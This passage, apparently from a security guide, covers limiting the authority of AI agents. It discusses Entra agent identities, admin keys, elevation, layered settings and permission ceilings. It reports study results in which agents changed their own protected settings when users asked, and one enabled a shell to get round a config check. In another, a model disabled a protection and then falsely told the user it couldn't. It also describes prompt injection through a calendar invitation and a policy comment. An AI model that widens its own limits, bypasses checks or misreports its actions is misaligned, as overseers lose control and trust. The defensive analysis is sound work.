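Agent identities have no credentials of their own, and Semperis, an identity security company, reports that Entra rejects attempts to add any. Signing in takes two steps. First, the blueprint presents its credential and receives an exchange token for a specific agent. The agent identity then presents the exchange token and receives an access token for the service it will use. In a test published in Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026), the access token lasted about ten minutes.

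An organisation can therefore have 40 agent identities and only one credential. If all the retailer's agents belonged to one blueprint, a thief with its credential could act as any of them and pay out up to 200,000 pounds a day, compared with 5,000 pounds for a single agent. The ten-minute limit wouldn't stop the thief, who could keep requesting new tokens. With eight blueprints of five agents each, the maximum would fall to 25,000 pounds a day per stolen credential, but the retailer would have eight credentials to protect.

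The blueprint's credential can also create agents. According to Microsoft, every blueprint principal automatically receives permission to create up to 250 agent identities, and an administrator can't revoke this permission without disabling or removing the principal. The retailer's template allows only 45 refund agents, so the retailer would have to enforce that limit itself.

When an outside supplier owns a blueprint, the credential stays in the supplier's directory. Compass Security showed that whoever holds it can create agents in the customer's organisation with any inheritable permissions the customer has approved. The retailer should list such a supplier among the parties it trusts, alongside its cloud provider.

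### What even an administrator can't give an agent

Microsoft Entra limits what people may grant to agents as well as what agents may do. No one can assign an agent the Global Administrator, Privileged Role Administrator or User Administrator role. Agents also can't have custom roles or join groups that Entra uses to assign roles. These blocks prevent mistakes that ordinary authorization would permit. For example, a hurried root administrator might try to clear an error by giving an agent every permission.

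A similar block covers Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs read and change data in Microsoft's cloud services. An agent can't receive permission to manage all applications, all user accounts or all role assignments, even with an administrator's consent. Microsoft's January 2026 list of 59 blocked permissions also included reading everyone's chats and creating more agent identities. Graph returns an error if an administrator tries to grant one of them, according to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users*.

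Microsoft describes the remaining roles as lower-privileged, such as reader roles, but in June 2026 the same page listed 84 roles that an agent could hold, and more than half had "Administrator" in their names. These included Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator, which manage an organisation's email and shared documents. An agent that controls the email system could be very dangerous to the retailer, because many services send password-reset links by email.

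Independent tests confirm that these roles are available to agents. Compass Security found that an agent could be an Exchange Administrator or a Windows 365 Administrator, the latter of which can manage security groups. Semperis tried to assign agent users the 32 roles that Microsoft labels privileged and succeeded with three: Global Reader, Security Reader and AI Administrator. The block therefore works for most roles with that label. But Semperis could also assign Exchange, SharePoint and Billing Administrator, which don't have the label but which it regards as Tier 0 in practice.

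AI Administrator is the most worrying of the three. *Ai Administrator* (2026), a record of changes to Microsoft's description of the role, calls it privileged and says that it manages agent identities and blueprints throughout their lifecycle. HandsOnTek's *AI Admin RBAC updates*, which reproduces a Microsoft notice, adds that holders of the role can create and delete agents' credentials. An agent with this role might therefore be able to issue itself a new credential. The block on Graph permissions might prevent this, since it covers permission to edit blueprints. The retailer should never give the role to an agent, so it does not need to test whether the block works.

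The blocks on permissions have larger gaps. Compass Security tried to grant an agent 1,041 permissions across 79 services. Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944. Most of those 944 may be harmless, but six are Graph permissions that Compass Security classes as dangerous or relevant to Tier 0. One of the six lets its holder assign directory roles. Another allows much the same actions as the blocked permission to manage all applications, including adding credentials to them.

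The weakness comes from listing the permissions agents can't have. Microsoft has to foresee every permission that is equivalent to a forbidden one, and any it misses remain available. For roles, it lists what agents can have, which is safer because agents can't be given a role that isn't on the list. The list of allowed roles still permits too much, but anyone who reads it can see that.

Neither block covers the retailer's own data. In its tests, Compass Security observed no restrictions on giving agents the separate roles that control resources in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, including Owner. If the retailer kept its refund policy in an Azure database, Entra would not stop an administrator from making agent 17 the Owner of that database.

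### Administrators, developers, owners and sponsors

Microsoft has created two roles for managing agent identities. One of them, the Agent ID Administrator, manages every kind of agent object in the organisation (*Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes*, 2026). Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* (2026) showed that this role could also take over accounts unrelated to agents. Microsoft has since patched the flaw, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft Entra ID’s New AI Agent Roles Could Be Abused* (2026).

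The Agent ID Developer role lets developers create blueprints for the agents they build, and Microsoft says that Entra makes them owners of those blueprints. Compass Security ran about 460 tests to see which roles and permissions could change which agent objects. Only 60 succeeded, but blueprint owners could make every change tested on a blueprint, including adding credentials and further owners. A developer who owns a blueprint can therefore sign in as any of its agents, with whatever permissions a root administrator has since given them.

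Under the retailer's scheme, issuing a credential requires a root administrator. The retailer can let developers own the blueprints for trial agents that handle invented orders, then have a root administrator take over ownership before the agents get permission to pay real refunds. The developer must lose ownership at that point, because an owner can make changes without either of the two roles.

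Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* describes owners as technical administrators, and sponsors as business owners who are responsible for an agent's purpose, its access reviews and how long it stays in service. In Compass Security's tests, sponsors could add other sponsors but had no other technical control. The tests didn't cover disabling an agent, which Microsoft says both owners and sponsors can do from their account page.

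This fits the principle that stopping an agent should require less authority than widening its powers. The retailer's head of customer service could sponsor the refund agents. She would decide whether the retailer still needed them and could switch one off at once, but she couldn't give it a new key. If she left the company, Entra would make her manager the sponsor. The manager may never have heard of the agents, so the retailer should choose the next sponsor itself.

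Organisations should test these roles in their own directories. Microsoft lists Cloud Application Administrator among the roles that can manage agent identities, but Compass Security found that users with that role couldn't control any of the agent objects.

### Operators and two rules for issuing

Each of the retailer's six operators has their own login. If they shared one, the log couldn't show which of them had resumed a faulty agent, and the other five would need a new password whenever one left. AWS recommends that human operators sign in through a central service instead of separate accounts in each part of the cloud. Sign-ins through the retailer's central service can expire at the end of each shift.

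Root administrators issue these logins, but operators also have to connect new devices. OpenClaw's rule for this, that people can't approve a device for scopes they lack, has a useful consequence when one approval leads to another:

scopes of the new device ⊆ scopes of the approver

The symbol means that everything on the left is also on the right. If an operator approves a tablet, and somebody uses the tablet to approve a phone, the phone can't have more authority than the operator had. The same limit applies to longer chains. The rule also covers scopes that a device already holds, so an operator who renews a root administrator's old laptop can't preserve its administrative access. OpenAI applies a similar rule to its administrative keys. According to its *Managing Admin keys in Admin Console*, a workspace administrator can edit only keys that they created, and only if their current role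 includes those keys' permissions.

The first administrator has no existing administrator to approve them, so OpenClaw uses a short-lived, single-use credential generated by a command on the computer that runs it. Anyone who controls that computer can therefore become an administrator, and the retailer has to protect the computer's login as carefully as any root login.

OpenClaw's second rule covers reusable tokens tied to a device. Once an organisation has set up roles, OpenClaw stops issuing these tokens to operators who sign in under their own names. It also refuses operator connections that present one without a verified identity. Requests made with only a device token don't carry the operator's name, so if a root administrator had restricted her to read-only access, the platform would have no role to look up and couldn't apply the restriction.

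As an exception to this rule, OpenClaw still accepts a shared password and treats anyone who knows it as a trusted operator. On some interfaces, a caller with the password receives the full default set of operator scopes even after requesting fewer. If an organisation sets up roles but keeps the shared password, the roles therefore restrict only people who choose to sign in by name.

### Root administrators and administrative keys

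A root administrator has two logins, one for everyday work and one for changes to the limits. Administrators read email and open attachments in their everyday sessions, where a malicious attachment can do only what the session allows. The retailer should also have few administrative logins. Microsoft recommends fewer than ten privileged role assignments in an organisation and displays a warning above that number.

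Software sometimes needs administrative access too, for example to remove accounts when people leave. Companies that sell access to AI models issue administrative keys for this purpose, separate from the ordinary keys that programs use to call the models. Mistral states in its *Admin API overview* that a standard key doesn't work for administration. OpenAI also restricts its administrative keys, which can call only administrative functions, according to its *Admin APIs*.

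Because OpenAI's administrative keys cannot call models, an agent given one in place of an ordinary key would fail at its first model call. Developers therefore have no reason to put an administrative key where the agent runs, and a developer who does so by accident finds out within seconds.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the administrative keys for its developer platform a distinct prefix, "sk-ant-admin01", so that people and scanning tools can recognise a leaked one. *Create an Admin API key* explains that only members with the admin role can create such a key, that they choose when it expires, and that the full key appears only once. They can't choose its permissions, however. If the retailer gave a program one of these keys to read its monthly costs, the program could also change members' roles. Anthropic's separate product for large organisations does allow a choice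 of permissions, which are fixed at creation.

A separate key for administration is less useful if an ordinary key can do the same work. According to Anthropic's *Admin API*, the interface also accepts a personal key that isn't restricted to one workspace (a subdivision of an organisation's account). This key has the same permissions as its owner. If a root administrator at the retailer put one in an agent's settings, the agent could manage the retailer's Anthropic account. Agents should have keys restricted to a single workspace.

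The theft of an administrative key is harder to recover from if the key can create other keys. Anthropic's administrative interface can rename or deactivate ordinary keys but can't create them. At OpenAI, only an organisation's owners can create an administrative key by hand, but OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* lists creating more administrative keys among the interface's functions. A thief with a sufficiently powerful key could therefore create another, so after a theft the retailer would have to check the whole list of keys as well as delete the stolen one.

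ChatGPT workspaces have their own administrative keys, and OpenAI warns that an owner's new key can default to all permissions and no expiry date. Nobody can change the expiry date later, so correcting it requires a new key. OpenAI advises custom permissions, an expiry date, and a separate key for each program that needs one.

### Temporary elevation

An administrative login that is permanently active is dangerous even if it is well protected. Temporary elevation gives a person higher authority for one task and removes it after a short period. Microsoft offers this for its directory roles through Privileged Identity Management and calls it just-in-time access. A root administrator who wants to change the refund limit requests the role, usually needs a colleague to approve the request, and loses the role an hour later.

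The difference in exposure is easy to calculate. Suppose a root administrator at the retailer needs the role twice a week, for an hour each time. Over 90 days, the hours in which the authority is live are:

standing key: 90 × 24 = 2,160 hours

temporary elevation: (90 ÷ 7) × 2 × 1 ≈ 26 hours

Elevation cuts the time the role is active to about one eighty-fourth, but the chance of a successful attack falls by less. A thief who could use the login only at a single random moment would have a 1 in 84 chance, or about 1.2 per cent, of finding the role active, but one who controls the administrator's laptop can wait. If the one-hour elevations are evenly spaced, one begins every 84 hours. A thief who stays for 24 hours then has about a 30 per cent chance (25 ÷ 84) of being there for part of one, and a thief who stays for four days is certain to be.

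Some hours are also more dangerous than others. During the 26 hours of elevation, the administrator is at the keyboard with a working session open, whereas a standing key may spend most of its 2,160 hours locked in a secret store. The damage doesn't grow steadily with time, because a thief needs only seconds to issue a new credential that keeps working after the hour of elevation ends. This calculation measures how long the authority is open to misuse. Estimating the probability of misuse would require knowing how attackers get in and how long they stay.

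The sum is still useful for finding the largest exposure. If the retailer's three root administrators all use temporary elevation, their combined total over 90 days is about 77 hours. One administrative key with no expiry date, forgotten in an old script, adds 2,160 hours. The retailer would gain much more from finding that key than from shortening each elevation to half an hour.

Elevation doesn't suit refund agents, which work all day and never need the highest tier. They can use short-lived tokens, but the lasting credential that renews those tokens is live for the whole 2,160 hours. Some systems avoid storing such a credential. With what Anthropic calls Workload Identity Federation, a program proves its identity through a service the organisation already trusts and receives a temporary token. Anyone who can change the list of trusted services can control who gets a token, so that permission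 belongs in the highest tier.

### The root credential

Every new AWS account starts with a root user, which signs in with an email address and password and has full access to the account. AWS advises customers to use it only for tasks that require it, which it lists. Most of these are rare, such as closing a standalone account or unlocking storage after someone has written a rule that shuts everyone out. The retailer is most likely to need the root user if its only administrator accidentally removes their own permissions, since the root user can restore them.

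AWS recommends never creating access keys for the root user, because programs can use them without a person present. Instead, people should sign in for each task or use a command that provides temporary credentials. AWS also requires a second factor, which the customer must register within 35 days of first signing in. It allows up to eight devices so that one lost phone doesn't lock everyone out.

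One group of administrators can keep the password and another the second factor, so that a member of each group has to be present for a sign-in. The retailer has only three root administrators, so dividing them into two groups would leave one person alone in a group, and nobody could sign in while that person was ill. The retailer could instead give the password to one root administrator and the finance director, and the second-factor devices to the other two root administrators, so that sign-in would still be possible if any one of them were absent.

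The recovery process can undermine this arrangement, because somebody who controls both the account's email inbox and its registered phone number can recover the root login without the password. AWS therefore advises that nobody should have access to both. The email address should forward to a group, and the retailer shouldn't use it for anything else. AWS also warns against keeping the password in a tool that depends on the same account, since a customer who forgot the password would lose access to the tool too. Storing the password in a sealed envelope in a safe avoids that problem.

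An organisation with several AWS accounts can remove most of its root credentials. New accounts created within the organisation have none by default, and the central management account can perform some of the tasks that would otherwise need them. If the retailer runs its agents in such an account, the only root credential it has to guard is the management account's. Root sign-ins should not occur in a normal month, so the retailer can send an alert for every one.

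### Common failures and their signs

An administrator can easily give an agent root credentials by mistake. For example, a root administrator might sign in to change a setting, then start a coding agent in the same terminal to help with a script. Programs started from a terminal normally inherit its environment variables, including any credential stored in them. Anthropic notes that its administrative token, once stored this way, applies to every call its tools make from that terminal. It recommends reserving a terminal for administration and removing the token when the work is done.

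An agent that uses an administrator's credentials does everything under the administrator's name, so the log contains no refusals to attract attention. There are two signs of this in the log. The administrator appears to make 200 requests in a minute or to work through the night, and the agent's own identity shows no activity during hours when people know it was running. The second sign is easier to miss because few organisations check for missing entries.

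One sign of a shared secret is that the same identity appears in several places at once. A retailer might see one operator login active in two cities, or one agent key on three servers. Another sign is that unrelated programs stop working when the retailer tries to replace the secret. People often respond by restoring the old secret, but each of those programs needs its own credential.

A key that serves two tiers causes no errors, so nobody complains about it. The retailer can find such keys by comparing the list of credentials that agents used for their work in the past 90 days with the list of credentials that changed the configuration. No credential should appear on both lists. Finding no overlap doesn't prove that the tiers are separate, because an agent's key may have administrative permissions that nobody has used yet. The retailer also has to check what the enforcement point would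 do if an agent tried to use those permissions.

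## Enforcing the tiers on every route to a setting

Hossain and Mahmud studied self-widening, which is an agent's change to its own settings that loosens a limit on it. They compared instructing agents to leave their limits alone with using a check in code. The instructions worked for some requests and failed for others, while the check stopped every forbidden change that reached it.

### What instructions stopped and what they missed

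Dispach's agents have one tool for reading their settings and another for changing them. The second tool checks that a new value has the right format, then saves it without asking the user to confirm. Hossain and Mahmud wrote 18 requests for an agent with these tools:

- Six indirect requests asked for a result that the agent could reach most quickly by changing a protected field, but didn't name the field. For example, one user wanted to call the agent's programming interface from a laptop on the same wifi, which meant changing the network address on which the agent listens.
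- Six direct requests named the change itself.
- Six controls asked for permitted changes, such as a new schedule, which a good safeguard should let through.

Every request included a statement that the agent could change its settings. In preliminary runs without that statement, the model replied that it couldn't do the task and changed nothing. The results therefore apply to agents whose users have invited them to adjust their settings.

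The main tests used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. For each case, Hossain and Mahmud recorded whether the model attempted a protected change and, separately, whether the new value was in the settings file afterwards.

| Safeguard | Indirect requests | Direct requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 attempted, 8 saved, of 36 | 17 attempted, 17 saved, of 36 |
| Instructions that name the six fields | 10 attempted, 10 saved, of 36 | 0 attempted, 0 saved, of 36 |
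| Instructions that describe the six effects | 0 attempted, 0 saved, of 36 | 19 attempted, 19 saved, of 36 |
| Both sets of instructions | 3 attempted, 3 saved, of 18 | 1 attempted, 1 saved, of 18 |
| Check at the point of writing | 3 attempted, 0 saved, of 36 | 23 attempted, 0 saved, of 36 |
| The same check, with the protected fields named in the tool descriptions | 0 attempted, 0 saved, of 35 | 25 attempted, 0 saved, of 36 |

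Without a safeguard, 25 of 72 requests (35 per cent) led to saved changes, as mentioned earlier. Instructions that named the fields stopped all the direct requests, which used the same names, but made no measurable difference to the indirect ones. Instructions that described the effects did the reverse. With both kinds of instruction, 4 of 36 requests still led to saved changes, compared with 12 of 36 in the same run without instructions.

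Hossain and Mahmud conclude that the model compares a prohibition with the wording of the request, not with the effect of the change. At the retailer, the instruction "never change the refund limit" might stop an agent when a user asks it to raise the refund limit, but not when a user asks it to make sure a customer gets her 140 pounds today. Whoever writes the instruction may miss this weakness, because their test requests will probably use the same words as the instruction.

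In every indirect case where the model saved a protected change, it was doing what the user had literally asked for. Hossain and Mahmud describe this as compliance rather than initiative. An agent can therefore loosen its own limits without having hidden aims or being directed by an attacker. Their original incident, in which an agent gave itself access to the home directory, didn't recur in 24 runs of a similar request, but the model changed the network address in 10 of the 12 unprotected cases that targeted that setting.

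Other models behaved similarly. A small version of Llama 3.2 that runs on an ordinary computer saved a protected change on 7 of 12 requests with no safeguard and on 8 of 11 with instructions that named the fields. In a pilot with no safeguard and one run per request, Claude Haiku 5.5 saved a protected change on 5 of 11 requests and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 8 of 11.

These rates are rough. Each type had only six wordings, and repeated runs of one wording tend to give similar results, so Hossain and Mahmud put the effective sample for each type nearer six than 36. All the runs also took place before a fault in Dispach was fixed. After the first model call in a turn, Dispach placed the user's message after the agent's actions in response to it. In 23 of 36 replies, Sonnet said the change had been made before the user asked for it. Hossain and Mahmud found the fault only by recording exactly what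 Dispach sent to the model, and they warn that some counts may change when they repeat the runs.

A larger sample might change the 35 per cent figure a lot in either direction. It is less likely to show that instructions can reliably enforce a tier, since a few saved changes are enough to establish that an instruction can fail.

### A check at the point of writing

The check inside Dispach's configuration tool, which guards the six protected fields, did hold. The two main models received 167 requests in total aimed at protected fields, attempted a protected change on 65 of them, and saved none. In the pilot, the models attempted 15 changes on 24 requests and saved none.

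As Hossain and Mahmud point out, the zero follows from the code. The 65 attempts are more informative because they show that the check had something to stop. By contrast, in an earlier test of a different Dispach safeguard, the model read six hostile web pages in each of three runs without attempting any harmful action, so the apparent success never tested the safeguard.

An agent's account of its actions is a poor substitute for these records. In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna switched off the protection that applies after an agent reads untrusted text, then told the user it couldn't do so. Anyone who read only the conversation would have counted this as a refusal.

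The check had little effect on ordinary work. Permitted changes succeeded in 22 of 35 and 20 of 32 cases with the check, compared with 21 of 36 without any safeguard. Most failures occurred because the model couldn't find the right setting.

Hossain and Mahmud then wrote 17 requests to find gaps. Some hid a protected field inside a larger block of settings, and others followed a refusal with a second message demanding the same result by other means. Without protection, GPT-5.6 Luna saved a protected value in 31 of 51 cases. With the check, it attempted a protected change in 33 of 98 cases and saved none. But when one user asked the agent to stop reporting that a command was denied, it enabled a shell in all five valid runs. An agent with a shell can edit the settings file directly, so the check protects only against changes made through the configuration tool.

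### Checking at the entrance and at the final write

A platform usually has several routes to the same setting. The retailer's root administrators might change the refund limit on the policy screen, through a programming interface, with a typed command in a chat window, or by importing a file. If each route has its own check, a developer can add a new route, forget the check, and leave the setting unprotected. For example, according to GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026), a second route to a protected setting in OpenClaw versions before March 2026 lacked the administrator check that guarded the first.

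The remedy is to put a check in the one function that stores the value and make every route call that function. Routes added later then get the check automatically. Each route also has to pass on the original caller's verified identity along with the new value. Otherwise, if the chat service forwards an operator's command under its own name, the function will treat the request as coming from a trusted internal program and save the change.

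A check at the entrance is still useful, because it has information that the final one lacks. Surapani and colleagues illustrate this with a calendar assistant. A user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and one invitation contains planted text that asks the assistant to email the user's salary details to an outside address. They consider four places for the check:

- A guard beside the model can see the proposed email, but it doesn't know that the idea came from an invitation unless other software supplies that information. A sub-agent that reaches the email tool by another path avoids the guard altogether.
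- A wrapper around the email tool can insist on internal addresses, but it can't distinguish this email from one that the user wanted.
- A gateway at the email service sees a valid token and an outside address, so without further information it has to block all outside email or let this message through.
- A guard in the software that coordinates the agents can make the right decision if it has a record of where each piece of text came from. But a call that goes around this software reaches the email service unchecked.

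Surapani and colleagues conclude that no single position provides both a view of the whole task and control over the final action, so they recommend layering several checks.

Configuration changes are easier to check than emails. Whether an email is acceptable depends on what the user wanted, but an agent should never be able to raise the refund limit, no matter who wants it to. The check at the final write can therefore reject the change based on the caller's tier alone. The earlier check matters more when the caller has authority. Suppose a root administrator asks an assistant to tidy up the policies, and one policy's comment field contains planted text recommending a £500 refund limit. If the assistant follows that text while using the administrator's login, the final check will accept the change. An earlier check that tracks the source of the text could stop it.

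Skipping either check would save the retailer too little time to be worthwhile. Surapani and colleagues estimate that reasoning about a task's scope and the source of its text could take tens to hundreds of milliseconds, which adds up when an agent makes hundreds of calls in a session. But the retailer handles only 60 configuration requests a week, so at 100 milliseconds each, full checks would take six seconds a week.

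### Storing settings where agents can't write

Anyone who can write directly to the file or database that holds a setting can bypass a check in the final function, as an agent with a shell can in Dispach. The platform must therefore store its settings under an account that the agents can't use. On a server, the account that runs the enforcement point can own the settings file, while the agents run under another account that can't change it. If an agent gets a shell, the operating system will then block the edit. In a database, the refund agents' tools can use a login that can read orders but can't write to the policy table.

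The same protection must cover everything the closure procedure found, including the enforcement point's code and the backups. It must also cover the folder that contains the settings file, because a program that can write to a folder can often replace files in it, even those it isn't allowed to edit.

This works only if the agent has no legitimate reason to write to the same place. Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, tested operating-system protections for agents' memory, instructions and settings, and found that file controls either were incomplete or also blocked legitimate updates. An operating system normally grants access to a whole file. If agent 17's notes on past customers are in the same file as its refund limit, the system can't let the agent update the notes without also letting it change the limit.

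The retailer can avoid this by storing each tier's data separately: agents' notes in one place, operators' working limits in another, and root administrators' policies and ceilings in a third. A false note planted in an agent's memory then can't alter the limit that the enforcement point reads.

### Lists of what agents may change

Some settings must remain editable by agents or operators, so the final check needs either a denylist of protected fields, like Microsoft's blocked permissions for agents, or an allowlist of editable fields, like Microsoft's permitted roles. The two can have the same effect until the platform gains new settings, which a denylist leaves editable by default and an allowlist protects.

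Suppose an update to the retailer's platform adds ten settings, two of which could loosen a limit. Under a denylist, anyone with access to the tool can change all ten until a developer protects the dangerous two. Under an allowlist, only a root administrator can change any of them until a developer releases the other eight. An operator who needs one of those eight will complain, probably on the same day, but nobody is likely to complain about being able to change the other two. *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026) reports that OpenClaw's manually maintained denylist had not kept up with new settings, and that its developers replaced it with an allowlist.

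Dispach's configuration tool accepts only fields on an allowlist, and the check on the six protected fields also applies. This check is necessary because an editable field can contain a protected one. For example, the list of chat channels contains the permitted senders, so the check searches for that field at any depth inside the new value.

Hossain and Mahmud tried 17 changes by hand to see how the two lists worked together. The check on protected fields blocked five. The allowlist blocked another four, which used an alternative spelling or replaced a whole block of settings at once. The tool saved the remaining eight, and none of these loosened a limit, according to Dispach's own checks.

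An allowlist should also limit the values a field can take, or it will permit changes such as enabling a shell in Dispach. For the retailer's tool lists, the permitted values would be the tools in its catalogue.

### Organisation settings that nobody below can override

Many agent platforms combine settings from several levels. Zhou and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which users set their preferences, projects set the available tools and file paths, and the organisation sets rules that projects can't override. Software often lets the most specific level override the others. This suits preferences, because a developer who likes short replies should get them whatever the company's default. For limits, the broadest level has to take priority, or the person whom a limit restricts could remove it.

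Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has five levels of settings. Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* lists them from highest precedence to lowest: the organisation's managed settings, options typed on the command line, a developer's own settings for one project, the project's shared settings, and the developer's general settings. Anthropic's *Managed settings* explains that the lower four levels cannot override a managed value, although a stricter value from a lower level still applies for a few security settings. For example, an organisation can cap how much effort the model may put into a task, and a developer can set a lower cap but not a higher one. The retailer's ceiling and working limit for refunds combine in the same way.

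Lists need more care. If the retailer's managed settings list the commands that Claude Code may run without asking, a developer can add commands to that list from a lower level. To prevent this, the retailer also has to set a lock that makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from lower levels. Claude Code accepts that lock only from a managed source. A managed choice of model is likewise only a default, which a developer can replace for one session unless the organisation also restricts the list of available models.

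OpenAI's *Managed configuration* for its coding agent, Codex, separates requirements, which users can't override, from managed defaults, which they can change during a session. Command rules in the requirements can require approval for a command or forbid it, but they can't allow one. If they conflict with a user's own rules, the most restrictive decision applies. A mistake in one of these rules can therefore block useful work but can't give Codex extra permissions.

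Project files deserve particular suspicion because they often come with strangers' code. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* states that Codex loads a project's settings only if the user trusts the project, and even then ignores changes to the model provider or to where usage records go. If a downloaded project could change the model provider, it could redirect the agent's model requests to a server of its author's choice.

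### When the rules are missing or damaged

A platform that can't read its own rules has to either stop or carry on without them, and Claude Code mostly stops. If a formatting error makes a managed settings file impossible to parse, Claude Code won't start. If only one value is unreadable and the setting has a single restrictive option, Claude Code applies that option until someone fixes the value. If it can't read the list of forbidden actions, it also ignores the accompanying list of permitted actions, so that the permissions never apply without their exceptions.

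However, a missing file doesn't count as a failure, so anyone who can delete the file can remove its rules. Sessions also start without those rules if the operating system denies Claude Code permission to read the file and no other managed source supplies a policy. An administrator could cause this by accident while trying to stop agents from writing to the file, which Claude Code still has to read.

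Codex can fetch an organisation's requirements from OpenAI's service and keep a signed copy on the computer. According to OpenAI, if Codex has no valid copy and can't reach the service, it continues without this layer of requirements. An organisation that can't accept this can also install a requirements file in a system folder on each computer, and Codex reads that file as a separate layer.

Stopping has a drawback too, because one typing error in a central file could halt every agent in a company. Anthropic accepts that risk for most restrictions, but not all. For example, one optional setting stops sessions from starting when the sandbox isn't available. Claude Code ignores this setting if its value is invalid, so that a mistake can't block every session across an organisation. For the retailer's refund limit, stopping is clearly better, since late refunds cost far less than unlimited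 ones.

An administrator may also believe a rule is in force when it isn't. If an organisation delivers managed settings in two ways, for example from Anthropic's servers and in a file on each laptop, Claude Code by default uses the higher-ranked source and ignores most of the other. It shows no warning, although its status command lists the sources it skipped. If a Codex user belongs to two groups, Codex applies only the first matching group's rules and doesn't fill gaps from the second.

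All of this assumes that developers don't control the top level. Anthropic notes that a developer with administrator rights on a laptop can edit the managed settings, and recommends management software that reinstalls those settings on a schedule. The settings also apply only to Claude Code, so a developer can avoid them by calling the model from another program. Layered settings give much stronger protection on the retailer's own servers, where neither agents nor operators have administrator rights.

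### Permission ceilings and the intersection rule

Cloud platforms offer a more general version of the same idea. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* describes a permission ceiling that administrators attach to a user or role. AWS also lets the software that starts a session limit that session further. An identity can then do only what all three allow:

effective permission = grant ∩ ceiling ∩ session scope

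The symbol ∩ means "the items that appear in both". Suppose a customer asks the retailer where her parcel is, and the platform starts a session for agent 17 to answer her. A developer has added gift cards to the agent's permissions by mistake, and nobody has granted the agent parcel tracking yet.

- grant = {look up orders, send replies, issue refunds, send gift cards}
- ceiling = {look up orders, send replies, issue refunds, track parcels}
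- session scope = {look up orders, send replies, track parcels}
- effective permission = {look up orders, send replies}

The ceiling and the session scope both exclude gift cards. The session scope also excludes refunds, because this customer hasn't asked for one. Parcel tracking is missing because it isn't in the grant, and neither a ceiling nor a session scope can add a permission.

Suppose agent 17 manages to grant itself every permission on the platform. Its effective set becomes the overlap between the ceiling and the session scope, {look up orders, send replies, track parcels}. The agent gains only parcel tracking, which does no harm. In a session about a cracked kettle, the scope would include refunds, but a new grant still couldn't add gift cards because they are outside the ceiling.

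AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends a permissions ceiling for every agent role because it holds even if somebody modifies the agent's policies. It also recommends session credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes, and organisation-wide limits above the individual ceilings. AWS warns against adding permissions whenever an agent reports an access error, without asking whether the agent should have had access. Each addition looks reasonable and nobody removes it later, so permissions accumulate, which a ceiling helps to limit.

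A ceiling is useful only if the identities it limits can't change it. AWS gives the example of María, an administrator who wants a colleague, Zhang, to create new users. She requires him to attach a standard ceiling to each one. She also forbids him to remove anyone's ceiling, including his own, or to edit the policies that define the ceilings. AWS enforces these rules, so when Zhang forgets to attach the ceiling to a new user, the request fails.

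Zhang can still create a user who can read stored files that he can't read himself. AWS acknowledges that María is in effect trusting him with those files. OpenClaw's rule for approving devices would prevent this because it stops people from granting scopes they lack. But if the retailer applied that rule to an administrator who creates refund agents, the administrator would need the power to issue refunds, which fits poorly with least privilege. AWS's arrangement limits what the administrator's own login can do but leaves an indirect way to issue refunds. Under either rule, the retailer has to assume that this administrator could cause refunds to be issued.

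The intersection rule also has an exception in AWS. It covers permissions attached to an identity, but administrators can attach permissions to the data instead. For example, if a rule on a stored password lets a named user in the same account read it, that user can do so unless the ceiling explicitly forbids it. Agents usually run under roles, and a ceiling does limit a rule that names a role, but not one that names a particular session of that role. The retailer's ceilings should therefore explicitly forbid any access to stored keys and any changes to the policies or the log, not just leave these permissions out.

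### Tying a credential to a configuration

Each of these mechanisms protects particular settings, and all of them depend on somebody having found every route to those settings. Surapani and colleagues discuss a proposal for detecting changes made by any route. They are concerned with agents that install plugins, connect to new tool servers or rewrite their own instructions. If the retailer authorises agent 17 and the agent later adds a tool, its credential still works, even though the agent can now do things nobody considered when authorising it.

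Under the proposal, the platform computes a fingerprint of the agent's configuration and ties the agent's credential to it. The fingerprint is a hash, a short string calculated from a longer text, and it changes if any character of that text changes. It covers the agent's instructions, the model's identifier, the list of tools and the contents of the agent's memory. When agent 17 next asked the payment system for a refund, its fingerprint would no longer match the one recorded with its credential, and the payment system would refuse until someone had authorised the new configuration. Surapani and colleagues compare this to measured boot, in which a computer records a fingerprint of each piece of software as it starts, so that another machine can check for tampering.

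The proposal would detect changes but not prevent them. It needs a trustworthy program to compute the fingerprint, because an agent that reported its own fingerprint could hide a change by reporting the old one. That program and the recorded fingerprints therefore belong in the highest tier.

The main difficulty is that much of an agent's configuration is written in ordinary language. Changing "100 pounds" to "£100" in the instructions alters the hash as completely as changing it to "1,000 pounds", although only the second edit matters. Surapani and colleagues say that the content must be hashed "meaningfully", but there is no established way to do that. A language model could compare the meanings, but nobody could test the model completely.

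Memory makes the problem worse because it changes constantly. If the retailer's 40 agents each add a note after every order, they produce 2,000 new fingerprints a day. Authorising them by hand, even at one minute each, would take more than 33 hours of work a day.

The retailer could leave memory out and compute the fingerprint from the model's identifier, the tool list, the fixed instructions and the policy version. These change rarely, and exact comparison suits all of them except the instructions, where even a corrected comma would change the fingerprint and somebody would occasionally have to spend a few minutes dealing with it. A false note in memory would go unnoticed, but the enforcement point would still apply the refund limit.

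Surapani and colleagues also suggest asking for new authorisation only after a significant change in what the agent can do. That requires a definition of "significant", which the test for the highest tier could supply. They leave open whether agents should be allowed to extend themselves at all outside a closed test environment. There is little reason to allow it for agents that do one narrow job, such as refunds. But a coding assistant that can't install a package would be far less useful, so its users will want some changes to go through, and a person will have to decide which.

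## Approving a highest-tier change

Suppose the retailer starts selling espresso machines that cost up to 450 pounds. The agents' 100-pound refund limit doesn't cover a faulty machine, so operators process each refund by hand. Ruth, the root administrator in charge of policies, wants to raise the limit to 500 pounds. Her login can edit the policy, but the retailer doesn't let anyone make such a change alone. Daniel, the root administrator in charge of identity records, has to approve it first.

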